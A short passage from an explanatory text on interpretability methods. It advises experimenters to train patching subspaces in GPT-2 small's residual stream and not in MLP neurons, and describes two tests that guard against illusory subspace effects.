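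If the experimenter does continue, the residual stream is the safest place to train a subspace. Everything a position has received so far passes through the stream, so no earlier signal can bypass the patch at that position. Makelov and colleagues recommend the stream for this reason, and they also recommend tests that go beyond the final output. An MLP layer's neurons are the riskiest place, because $W_{\text{out}}$ maps three quarters of their dimensions to zero in GPT-2 small. A subspace trained on these neurons should keep its effect when the part that $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to zero is removed, and it should do clearly better than one trained in a layer with random weights. If it fails either test, the experimenter should report the effect of the whole layer instead.
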